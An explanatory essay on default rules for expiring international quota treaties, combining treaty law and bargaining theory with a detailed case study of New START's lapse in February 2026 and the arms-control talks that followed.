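# Default rules for international quotas when renegotiation stalls

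## What a default rule is and how it shapes the talks

An international quota regime is an agreement that limits the total amount of something (the cap) and divides that total among states (their shares). States have drawn up such agreements for nuclear missiles, greenhouse gases, river water, coffee, oil and whales, and some researchers have proposed one for the computing power that trains AI models. The caps and shares usually hold for a fixed term, and the parties do not always agree on new ones before it ends. A default rule is whatever applies if no new agreement is in force by that deadline. It may be written into the treaty or follow from general treaty law, and sometimes governments improvise it in the last week before the deadline.

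Suppose two states, A and B, fish the same stock. Their treaty allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year, 7,000 for A and 3,000 for B, and the limits expire at midnight on 31 December. If the states have not agreed on new limits by then, the default rule determines what their boats may catch from 1 January.

| Default | What it means | Limits for A and B on 1 January (tonnes) | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
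| Lapse | The limits end on the deadline and nothing replaces them | None | None |
| Zero default | Without a new allocation the permitted amount is nil | 0 and 0 | Legal duty |
| Rollover | The old cap and shares continue automatically until a new agreement replaces them | 7,000 and 3,000 | Legal duty |
| Ratchet | The limit changes by a preset step for each period without agreement (here, a cut of 5% a year) | 6,650 and 2,850 | Legal duty |
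| Provisional application | The states apply an agreed text as binding before it has formally entered into force (here, a new split that both have signed) | 5,500 and 3,500 | Legal duty, which either state can normally end by notice |
| Informal adherence | Both governments declare that they will keep to the expired limits | 7,000 and 3,000 | Political promise |

If talks fail, lapse leaves the fishery open and the zero default closes it. Rollover and informal adherence produce the same catch at first, but they give B different options if A's fleet lands 8,000 tonnes, more than the old quota allows. Under rollover, A has broken a treaty and B has legal remedies. Under informal adherence, B can do little more than protest or stop limiting its own catch.

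The six also differ in when somebody has to choose them. Drafters can write a zero default, a rollover or a ratchet into the treaty years ahead. Provisional application is possible only once there is a finished text to apply. Governments mostly use informal adherence when the default was lapse and they realize, close to the deadline, that they do not want a lapse.

### Three kinds of stall

"The talks have stalled" can describe three different legal situations. In the simplest, the old limits have expired and the parties have not agreed on new ones, so any limit must come from the old text or a new political promise. This happened in February 2026, when the limits of New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired.

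In other cases, negotiators have agreed on a revision but parliaments have not yet ratified it. The time between agreement and entry into force is called the ratification gap, and it can last for years. The default determines whether the old or new figures apply during that time. Members of the International Monetary Fund keep their old quotas until enough of them have approved the new ones, while some parties to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases applied new targets before these entered into force.

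A treaty can also remain in force after its quotas expire. A and B might have a permanent fisheries treaty with inspectors, a secretariat and an annual meeting, but a table of catch limits that stops at 2026. They would still have everything needed to run a quota, so restarting one would be easy. But unless the drafters settled the point, the missing 2027 figure could mean either that no limit applies or that no catch is lawful, and each party will choose the reading that suits its fleet.

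### What treaty law supplies

If the parties have not written a default rule, general international law partly supplies one. Most of that law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in 1980. Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties. Article 54 lets a treaty end as its own provisions specify, or at any time if all the parties consent. An expiry date is such a provision, so when it passes, the treaty is no longer in force and the duty to respect the shares ends. By default, then, a fixed-term quota lapses. Article 43 preserves any duty that a state would owe independently of the treaty, but no general rule of international law assigns B 3,000 tonnes of fish.

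A treaty without an end date, by contrast, stays in force, and its old quotas continue. Under article 56, if the text doesn't mention termination or withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Whether quotas lapse or roll over can therefore depend on a single line in the final clauses. General law never creates zero defaults or ratchets. The parties have to write them into a treaty that stays in force after its quotas expire, because a treaty that has ended can neither forbid nor permit fishing.

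Under article 40, an amendment to a treaty with more than two parties does not bind a party that declines to join it, and the old text still governs that party's relations with the rest, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the states that gain from a new split ratify it and the states that lose stay with the old one, two sets of shares are valid at once, and together they may add up to more than the cap.

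Articles 18 and 25 deal with the ratification gap. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not unduly delayed. This protects a quota only weakly, because although fishing the stock to collapse would presumably defeat the purpose of a treaty to conserve it, exceeding an unratified share by a few hundred tonnes probably would not.

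Article 25 goes further by allowing states to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally if the treaty so provides or if they have agreed to do so in some other way. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, explains the consequences in its non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). According to the guide, provisional application creates a legal duty unless the parties agree otherwise. They must perform the text in good faith, and a breach brings international responsibility as any other breach does. The agreement can take the form of a separate treaty, a conference resolution, or a declaration by one state that the others expressly accept. The guide mentions one case that is hard to reconcile with the requirement of express acceptance. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has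 no clause on provisional application, and the other parties merely did not object.

Provisional application lets parties start applying a treaty quickly. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, four months before it entered into force. Provisional application can also last a long time. The International Law Commission points to commodity agreements that never entered into force, but whose members agreed to keep applying them provisionally past their end dates.

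The weakness of provisional application is that a state can end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission considered adding a notice period like the twelve months in article 56 but decided against it, partly because there was little practice to draw on and partly to keep article 25 flexible. Two governments that want stability during a long wait for ratification therefore have to write a notice period into their agreement themselves. No one can impose provisional application on a reluctant state either, and the UN General Assembly underlined that it is essentially voluntary when it welcomed the guide in December 2021.

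### How the default moves the bargain

The default rule matters even when the talks succeed, because each side judges any offer against what it would get without a deal. That amount is its fallback payoff.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the idea its standard form. He imagined two rational negotiators of equal skill who fully know each other's preferences. If they do not cooperate, they get an outcome that economists now call the disagreement point. Nash set a few conditions for a reasonable settlement, including that no alternative would be better for both parties and that parties in symmetrical positions are treated alike. He proved that only one settlement meets all the conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When the parties can compensate each other in money, this settlement gives them equal gains.

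Let the deal be worth V in total, and let d_A and d_B be the fallback payoffs. Each party gets its own fallback plus half of what the deal adds, so for A:

A's payoff = d_A + (V − d_A − d_B) / 2 = (V + d_A − d_B) / 2

The right-hand form shows that A's payoff depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, not on their level. A default that hurts both sides equally therefore does not change the division and only makes failure to agree worse for both.

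Suppose a new deal is worth 104 in total. Under rollover, A would be left with 60 and B with 40 if talks failed, so the deal adds 4. They split this equally and end up with 62 and 42. Under lapse, each would be left with 30, so the deal adds 44, each takes 22, and both end up with 52. The deal's total value and the parties' bargaining skill are the same in both cases, but changing the default from rollover to lapse moves 10 units from A to B. A will therefore probably argue for rollover and B for lapse, and their argument over the default clause is largely an argument over the next set of shares.

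Lapse also puts more at stake. If talks under lapse fail with probability p, the expected total is

(1 − p) × 104 + p × 60 = 104 − 44p

Rollover leaves a total of 100 even if the parties never agree again. The expected total under lapse falls below 100 once p exceeds 4/44, or about 9%.

This comparison favors lapse because it assumes that talks under rollover always fail. If they fail with probability q, rollover yields 104 − 4q, and lapse does better only when p is less than q/11. In this example, a defender of lapse therefore has to argue that fear of the deadline makes failure more than eleven times rarer than it is under rollover.

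B may still prefer lapse. Its expected payoff under lapse is 52 − 22p, where p is the risk of failure, compared with a certain 40 under rollover if the talks produce no agreement. B therefore does better under lapse until p reaches 6/11, or about 55%. When p is between 9% and 55%, lapse makes B better off but leaves the two parties worse off in total. This is a reason to settle the default early, while the parties are still unsure which of them will benefit from the old shares.

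An even split assumes that neither side controls the offer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when one side does. In their setting, the American local referendum, officials propose a budget, voters accept or reject it, and a "reversion rule" fixes what the town spends if they reject it. The officials want as much spending as they can get. If rejection means zero spending, a voter who wants 100 and dislikes an excess as much as an equal shortfall will accept anything up to 200. If rejection means 80, she will refuse anything above 120. Romer and Rosenthal proved that in majority votes, as long as the reversion level is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never lowers the budget that passes and may well raise it. Officials can threaten voters with the reversion level, and "the worse the status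 quo, the greater this threat". Their two usual examples of a reversion level, zero and last year's spending, correspond to a zero default and a rollover.

A later change in Oregon came close to an experiment. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this safety net sharply limited officials' power to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School districts are very different from sovereign states, and a referendum needs only a majority, while a treaty needs every party's consent. Still, when the default changed, real behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts.

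Applying this result to A and B reverses the earlier ranking. If A can make B a final offer, it needs to give B no more than B's fallback. Under rollover, B gets 40 and A gets 64; under lapse, B gets 30 and A gets 74. A now prefers lapse by 10 units, the same margin by which it preferred rollover when the two split the gain evenly. The old shares alone therefore don't show which party a harsh default will help. That also depends on who can make the last offer, or who loses less by waiting for one.

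The figure of 30 for each side under lapse also depends on what both states do once the limits end, and both can prepare for that while they talk. A might order new trawlers in the last year of the treaty, to improve its own position without a deal and worsen B's. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargaining in which threats play a part, and this describes an approaching lapse better than a fixed disagreement point does. Rollover leaves less room for such preparations, because the old shares still bind if the talks break down.

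### When the last deal becomes the next default

The example treats the talks as a single round, but quota talks recur. Under rollover, whatever the parties sign this year becomes the fallback for the next round. Theorists call this an endogenous status quo (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining*, 2022).

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) shows how parties behave when each decision becomes the default for the next round. Two players choose repeatedly between two policies. Events shift their preferences before each round, and the current policy stays unless both vote to change it. In the last round, each player votes for the policy it prefers at that moment, because no later round depends on the result. In earlier rounds, a vote also helps set the next default, which matters only when the players disagree. Each player therefore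 favours the policy it expects to want when they disagree, and will give up something today to have it in place. Dziuda and Loeper call this tendency "partisanship".

In their example, every party in a legislature would like to spend more during a recession. Fiscal conservatives may still vote no, because they expect their opponents to block a return to lower spending afterwards. The same problem can arise with fishing quotas. After a bad season, both A and B would be better off with a temporary cut to 6,000 tonnes. B refuses, because 6,000 tonnes would become the rollover figure, and A could hold the quota there after the stock recovers.

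Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that players disagree more often than they would under a fixed default. Under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players never agree again, even when their preferences are almost the same. A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018), finds that the effect grows with the degree of consensus required and the volatility of the environment. Both tend to be high in an international quota regime, because all or nearly all parties must consent, and stocks, prices and technologies change.

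Dziuda and Loeper conclude that, under mild conditions, an automatic sunset makes the players better off on the whole. A sunset in their sense returns the parties to one designated policy whatever they did last. The players benefit because today's concession no longer affects tomorrow's fallback. The designated policy might be no limits, a zero catch, or the treaty's original 7,000 and 3,000, so the result is not quite a case for lapse. A rollover to the founding shares, with every later adjustment expiring on schedule, would also keep concessions from changing the fallback, and it would never leave the fishery open.

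Other models favour the endogenous status quo. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, by Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), models two parties dividing a fixed budget each period between a public good and transfers to themselves. Mandatory spending on the public good continues until someone changes it, while discretionary spending needs new approval each period. Mandatory spending yields more of the public good. Viewed from the start, it is also better for both parties when they are patient, not too polarised, and likely to lose power soon. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) treat discretionary money as money that nobody receives without a new agreement, which corresponds to a default quota of zero.

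The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the parties fear most. A rolling default makes them reluctant to agree to changes if they mainly fear being stuck with a concession after conditions change, but it reassures them if they mainly fear the other side's next turn in power. States that divide a fish stock or a missile ceiling do not take turns in power over each other, so reluctance seems the more likely result, though a regime with a rotating chair or weighted votes has both effects to some degree.

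A rolling default can also produce lopsided results when veto power is unequal. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* models a committee that repeatedly divides a fixed sum, with one member holding a veto. Whatever the initial division, the veto holder eventually gets arbitrarily close to the whole sum, though this takes longer when members are more patient. Neither side can do this to the other in a treaty between A and B, because each has a veto. The risk applies to organisations in which one large member can block a change of shares and the rest can outvote each other.

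### Why states accept an end date at all

States mostly do not make their agreements permanent, even though permanent quotas might seem to avoid the trouble that expiry creates. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied the reasons for two decades. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) finds that the typical agreement in a random sample from the United Nations' treaty collection has a finite term. Just over half of the environmental agreements have one, as do more than 80% of the economic ones.

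Uncertainty about who will gain explains much of this. In the formal model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), parties learn only by experience how an agreement divides its benefits. The less they know at the start, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos adds that finite terms become more common as states grow more averse to risk, and less common as the cost of renegotiating rises.

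The best case in Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is a quota regime, the 1962 International Coffee Agreement. In the talks, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance of the market, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that a permanent division would have been intractable. A limited term let both groups sign because the shares would be renegotiated. This happened in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one.

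End dates also shorten negotiations. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), found in a random sample that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate. States have more reason to bargain longer over a division that may last forever. Part of the gap may instead arise because states choose permanent agreements for the subjects that are hardest to settle anyway.

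The default rule determines how much of this benefit the parties actually get. An African exporter accepted a small share in 1962 because it would not last. If the agreement had rolled over automatically, Brazil could have kept its 39.2% by refusing to agree to anything else, and the promise to reopen the shares would have meant very little. When a fixed term is followed by an unconditional rollover, any party that prefers the old shares can make them permanent. Latecomers who foresee this will bargain in the first round as if the shares were permanent, which delays agreement.

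### What the worked example leaves out

The example assumes that the parties receive the total of 104 as soon as the negotiators agree. Real deals must first be ratified, and the default applies until then. Suppose the benefits build up evenly over a ten-year term and ratification takes two years. Under lapse, even if agreement is certain, the total is 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 60 = 95.2, which is less than rollover gives without a deal. The break-even delay is again 1/11 of the term, or about eleven months. Provisional application would remove this loss, so it is valuable to A and B jointly even though it doesn't help them agree.

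A signed deal may also never be ratified. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model talks in which one government may lose the next election and its successor may not honour what it signed. They cite the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. In the example, p has to include the chance that a signed deal fails at home as well as the chance that no one signs, so it is not hard for p to exceed the 9% threshold.

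The example also leaves out cheating. Rollover guarantees the 100 only if both fleets stay within their shares, and a party that has come to hate its share has a strong reason to underreport its catch or withdraw. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that any party can leave at any moment and that favour one party, although nobody knows at the outset which. Years of rollover under unpopular quotas give the disfavoured party time to learn that it is disfavoured. Its fallback is then whatever it can get by leaving, rather than the drafters' 40.

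Last, the calculation assumes that payoffs stay constant. In practice, a rolled-over quota loses value as it ages, because a catch limit set for one decade's boats and fish stock may suit the next decade badly. If the value of rollover falls from 100 to 90, lapse remains the better default until its risk of failure reaches 14/44, or about 32% instead of 9%. The case for rollover is therefore strongest when the deadlock is short and the thing being regulated changes slowly. For a long deadlock over something that changes fast, drafters need a default that can change the numbers without a new agreement, and only a ratchet, among the six, can do this.

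## New START: limits that lapsed in February 2026

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until 5 February 2026. It had a fixed end date and no rule for what should follow, so the limits lapsed when the two governments failed to replace it. Ten months later, there is no public sign that either country has deployed many more weapons. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023, though the number of weapons stayed roughly at the levels set by the treaty.

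### Equal limits and a single extension

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to come down to its limits, which the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists. Each country could have no more than:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
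- 700 deployed missiles and bombers, counting intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which are launched from land), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not

The shares were equal, and later disputes were mostly about what the cap left out. The treaty counted the warheads on board each missile but assumed one per bomber, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). Warheads in storage did not count, so a submarine missile built for eight warheads could carry four, with the other four in storage, and use only four of the quota. Negotiators included the ceiling of 800 to make breakout harder, since a country with few spare launchers has little room for extra missiles, but the ceiling did not limit the empty warhead spaces on missiles already deployed.

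Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At ten of them, inspectors picked one missile at a base and counted its warheads, which stayed covered. The governments exchanged totals twice a year and notified each other in between when weapons moved in or out of service. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and met in a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle disputes.

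Under article XIV, the treaty ran for ten years unless a new agreement replaced it sooner, and the parties could extend it by up to five years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* explains that the treaty allowed only one extension. In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Two weeks into his presidency, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They did so on 3 February 2021, two days before the limits would have lapsed.

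Unlike an automatic rollover, the extension clause required the consent of both governments and could be used only once. After its use in 2021, the treaty provided no way to extend the limits past 5 February 2026.

### Verification ended first

The two governments agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, and Russia refused. On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He would resume it only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and the United Kingdom joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its own data from March and most notifications from June, and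 called both steps lawful countermeasures.

New START has no suspension clause. The US government considered Russia's suspension legally invalid and held that Russia was still bound by every obligation. Russian officials disagreed but said Russia would keep to the central limits anyway. For the treaty's last three years, the two governments disputed whether Russia owed inspections and data, while both said they were respecting the same limits.

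Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year. The department could not certify compliance. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that three annual reports in a row had not confirmed that Russia was within the warhead limit.

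Satellites can see silos, submarines and bombers, but a missile with three warheads looks much like one with four. Inspectors used to be able to choose a missile at short notice and check its declared warhead count, and the risk of being caught discouraged false declarations. Without inspections, intelligence agencies must infer the number of warheads from other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this evidence can be quite good, since it was the basis for the American suspicion about 2024. It seems good enough to detect an excess of several hundred warheads, but not to settle a dispute over twenty.

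### The last five months

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include a return to inspections or data exchange. Donald Trump told a reporter in October that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied. In an interview with *The New York Times* published on 8 January 2026, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." On 4 February, the Russian foreign ministry complained that the United States had deliberately left Russia's ideas unanswered.

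That night, two of Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, where they had met for talks on Ukraine. The State Department's arms control officials took no active part. On 5 February, the day the treaty expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* reported that the two sides were close to a deal to observe its terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new one. Two of the outlet's sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan, and a US official said it could only be "a handshake", because the law did not permit another extension.

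The White House press secretary said she knew of no such deal. That afternoon Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START, which he said was badly negotiated and "grossly" violated by Russia. The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that there had been an understanding in Abu Dhabi, which he described as taking "responsible positions" and starting negotiations soon.

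On 11 February, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was observing a moratorium on exceeding the old limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). He added that he had reason to think the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. When asked on 17 February whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the limits, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, answered, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Yeaw also said that the limits no longer bound the United States.

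These statements contradict each other less than they first seem to. The envoys may well have agreed on a plan that Trump then declined to approve, and Peskov mentioned no numbers when he described the understanding. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), it was unclear whether any informal understanding existed. Only Russia has made a promise on record. It adheres to the limits informally and conditionally, while the United States has promised nothing but so far appears to behave in much the same way.

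Under US domestic law, a political commitment was the only quick option. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it insisted that further arms reduction agreements take the form of treaties, which need its consent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that the president can still make political commitments that may not require Senate approval. In the last week before New START expired, the government could therefore promise restraint, but it had little chance of making that promise legally binding. The two countries had been in the same position between START I and New START.

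### Three losses at different times

With New START, the loss of legal limits, the loss of verification and the growth of the arsenals have separate dates. They are easy to confuse because all three sound like the end of arms control.

| Period | Legal limits | Verification | Russia's deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | In force | Inspections, data and notifications | Within the limit |
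| 2020 to February 2023 | In force | Data and notifications, no inspections | 1,549 in September 2022 |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | In force in the US view; suspended in Russia's, with a promise to keep the numbers | Each side's own satellites and other intelligence | No large excess, possibly a small one in 2024 |
| Since February 2026 | None | Each side's own satellites and other intelligence, which the other may now obstruct | Apparently close to the old limit |

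The best public estimate since the treaty expired comes from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. They write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits", but estimate that it has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, compared with the old limit of 1,550. Part of the difference comes from the counting rules, because their total includes about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one per bomber. Even without counting bombers, though, their estimate is 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596, which is 46 above the limit. An excess of 3% is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, so the figures are not evidence of a breakout, and nobody outside the Russian government can say whether Russia is just above or just below 1,550. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in the estimates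 to fall further the longer there is no new data.

Militarnyi's *China, Russia, and North Korea Increase Deployed Nuclear Warheads* (2026), published in September, also reports a rise in Russia, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Those figures are for January 2026, when the treaty was still in force, so the lapse cannot have caused the rise.

Russia faces the same problem. Lavrov's moratorium depends on American restraint, but the United States stopped sharing its own data in 2023, so Russian officials have to judge from intelligence whether that condition still holds. If they wanted to end the moratorium, they might be able to justify it with a disputed estimate.

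The treaty's expiry ended the promise not to interfere with satellites and the standard for complaints about excess warheads, both of which had survived the suspension. Specialists interviewed by CFR explain that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts have more reason to suspect that an attack is under way. In January 2025, the US government called a possible excess of a few warheads a "serious compliance concern", but since February 2026 even an excess of 500 would break no treaty. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that negotiated agreements go beyond informal understandings because everyone accepts that a deviation from them matters.

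Poor verification can also make arsenals grow without any decision to race. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to widen from a narrow figure to a range. Commanders who must plan for the top of the range will then "probably ask for more stuff". The inspections ended six years ago, so this process would have begun long before the treaty expired.

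### How fast each side could load its stored warheads

Breakout here would mostly mean moving warheads from storage onto existing missiles and bombers, which specialists call uploading. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add, and Kristensen and colleagues have estimated how quickly Russia could do it.

| Added to | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
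| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, beginning within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, within hours or days |
| Submarines | Realistically 400 to 500 warheads, in many months | 200 to 300 warheads, in months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads; refilling 50 empty silos would take several years | About 400 warheads, in several years |

Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. Neither country is likely to deploy as many warheads as it could. Bombers loaded with live weapons are vulnerable to accidents and terrorist attacks. If every missile on a submarine carries eight warheads, the crew cannot fire just a few. The Pentagon would also have to find staff and money to load the extra warheads while it replaces its missiles, submarines and bombers, a program that is already late and over budget.

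The US government prepared for the lapse while the treaty was still in force. The defense policy act for 2025 authorized the Air Force to make its conventional-only B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again once New START had expired. The Navy had closed four launch tubes on each ballistic missile submarine to meet the treaty's limits, and a July 2025 budget act provided $62 million to reopen them, with work to start after 1 March 2026. Like A's order for new trawlers in the fisheries example, these preparations broke no rule.

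So far, public reports show only that the United States is ready to deploy more nuclear weapons. After the treaty expired, the Air Force told TWZ that it could make all its B-52s nuclear-capable and put several warheads on its Minuteman III missiles "if directed by the President" (*USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). The outlet reported no such order. Of the 76 B-52s, 30 carry only conventional weapons. Crews converted them by removing a switch, a connection box and some cables, and Russia complained in 2018 that the change would be easy to reverse. New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, so converting all 30 back would have added 30 warheads to the count, although the planes could carry 480 to 600 weapons at 16 to 20 each.

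Reopening submarine tubes is slower. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to take several months, if not years, and to meet opposition within the government. The closed tubes and modified bombers satisfied the treaty while it lasted, but left both governments unsure how much restraint would outlast it. This matters to drafters because, once a treaty lapses, a country can restore equipment it has only switched off but not equipment it has destroyed.

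### Should the United States have accepted the offer?

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US delegation that negotiated New START, argued for accepting another year of limits before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February, two days before the treaty expired. Her main reason was that the United States would be worse off if it had to deal with the Chinese build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign". She also warned that if the United States began to add warheads, Russia could add them faster. One more year of limits would have kept Russia's larger arsenal steady while the US government decided how to respond to China's smaller, growing one.

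The published estimates support only part of this. Russia holds more warheads in reserve, by CFR's account, and could load its bombers quickly. But the United States has at least as much room for more warheads on its missiles and bombers, and Russia would need several years to change the load of its land-based missiles. A Russian sprint seems possible, but a lasting Russian lead seems less likely. The argument is stronger without the sprint, because a race in which both countries add several hundred warheads is expensive and leaves them roughly where they started. Vaynman made the same objection to uploading, since Russia and China would presumably increase their numbers in response.

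Opponents of the offer also cited China, which has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, almost three times what it was in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Pentagon, told CFR that China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover, and that he would put somewhat more warheads on existing missiles. On this view, a bilateral cap with Russia limits the American arsenal without accounting for China's.

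Another objection was that New START did not cover Russia's tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has almost 1,800 of them. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in this category an "intolerable disadvantage". Yeaw counted six categories, strategic and theater weapons for each of three countries, and said that the treaty covered only two. The treaty also left out some new Russian systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

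Finally, the offer did not include verification. Some experts CFR consulted see no use in limits that nobody can check. Accepting the offer would also have given Russia a cap on American forces after Russia had ended the inspections, so Russia would have faced little penalty for suspending the treaty.

These objections are stronger against a long renewal than against the single year on offer. At the pace the Pentagon projects, China would add about 100 warheads in a year, and the United States could have spent that year preparing to deploy more warheads without deploying them. Refusing the offer did not bring back inspectors or limit any tactical weapons. Trump's claim that Russia was grossly violating the treaty was fair regarding inspections and data sharing, but the last evidence the US government made public showed that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at most.

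The better argument for refusing the extension is that the United States might have traded it for talks on tactical weapons, since Russia had asked for it and presumably wanted it. But if Gottemoeller is right about Russian uploading, the lapse hurt the United States at least as much as Russia, so by Nash's logic the threat to let the limits lapse was weak. The refusal had produced no negotiations by December 2026.

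### Talks about talks

As New START ended, the US government sought to include China in the negotiations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China. China's disarmament ambassador replied on 6 February that China would not join at this stage, and that the two countries with far larger arsenals should cut first. He also urged the United States to respond positively to Russia's offer. China had little to gain from joining, since its own forces were no more restricted after the lapse than before.

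The American position was somewhat flexible. In January, Trump said he would "do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", and in June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, spoke of American signals that the two countries might discuss strategic stability on their own. He added that no such dialogue was under way and that it would require a change in US policy toward Russia, according to the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (Российская газета, *Рябков*, 2026). That demand goes back to the 2023 suspension. Russia will not treat arms control as a separate subject while it is in conflict with the United States over Ukraine.

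On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China. The last of the four points in their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits, dates or format for talks.

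Xi's published remarks may have signaled some movement. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that they left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese would stop building only if he gave up 2,000 weapons, more than the entire deployed force New START had allowed the United States. He called giving them up "a hard thing" to do.

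Ryabkov lowered expectations the next day. He said there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to the newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov was slightly more optimistic, saying the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

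Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the summit a missed opportunity in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026). The three countries, with France and the United Kingdom, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. This would again rely on informal adherence, but it would cover more countries and use current force sizes as the limits instead of the expired ones. Warheads would still have to be counted without inspectors.

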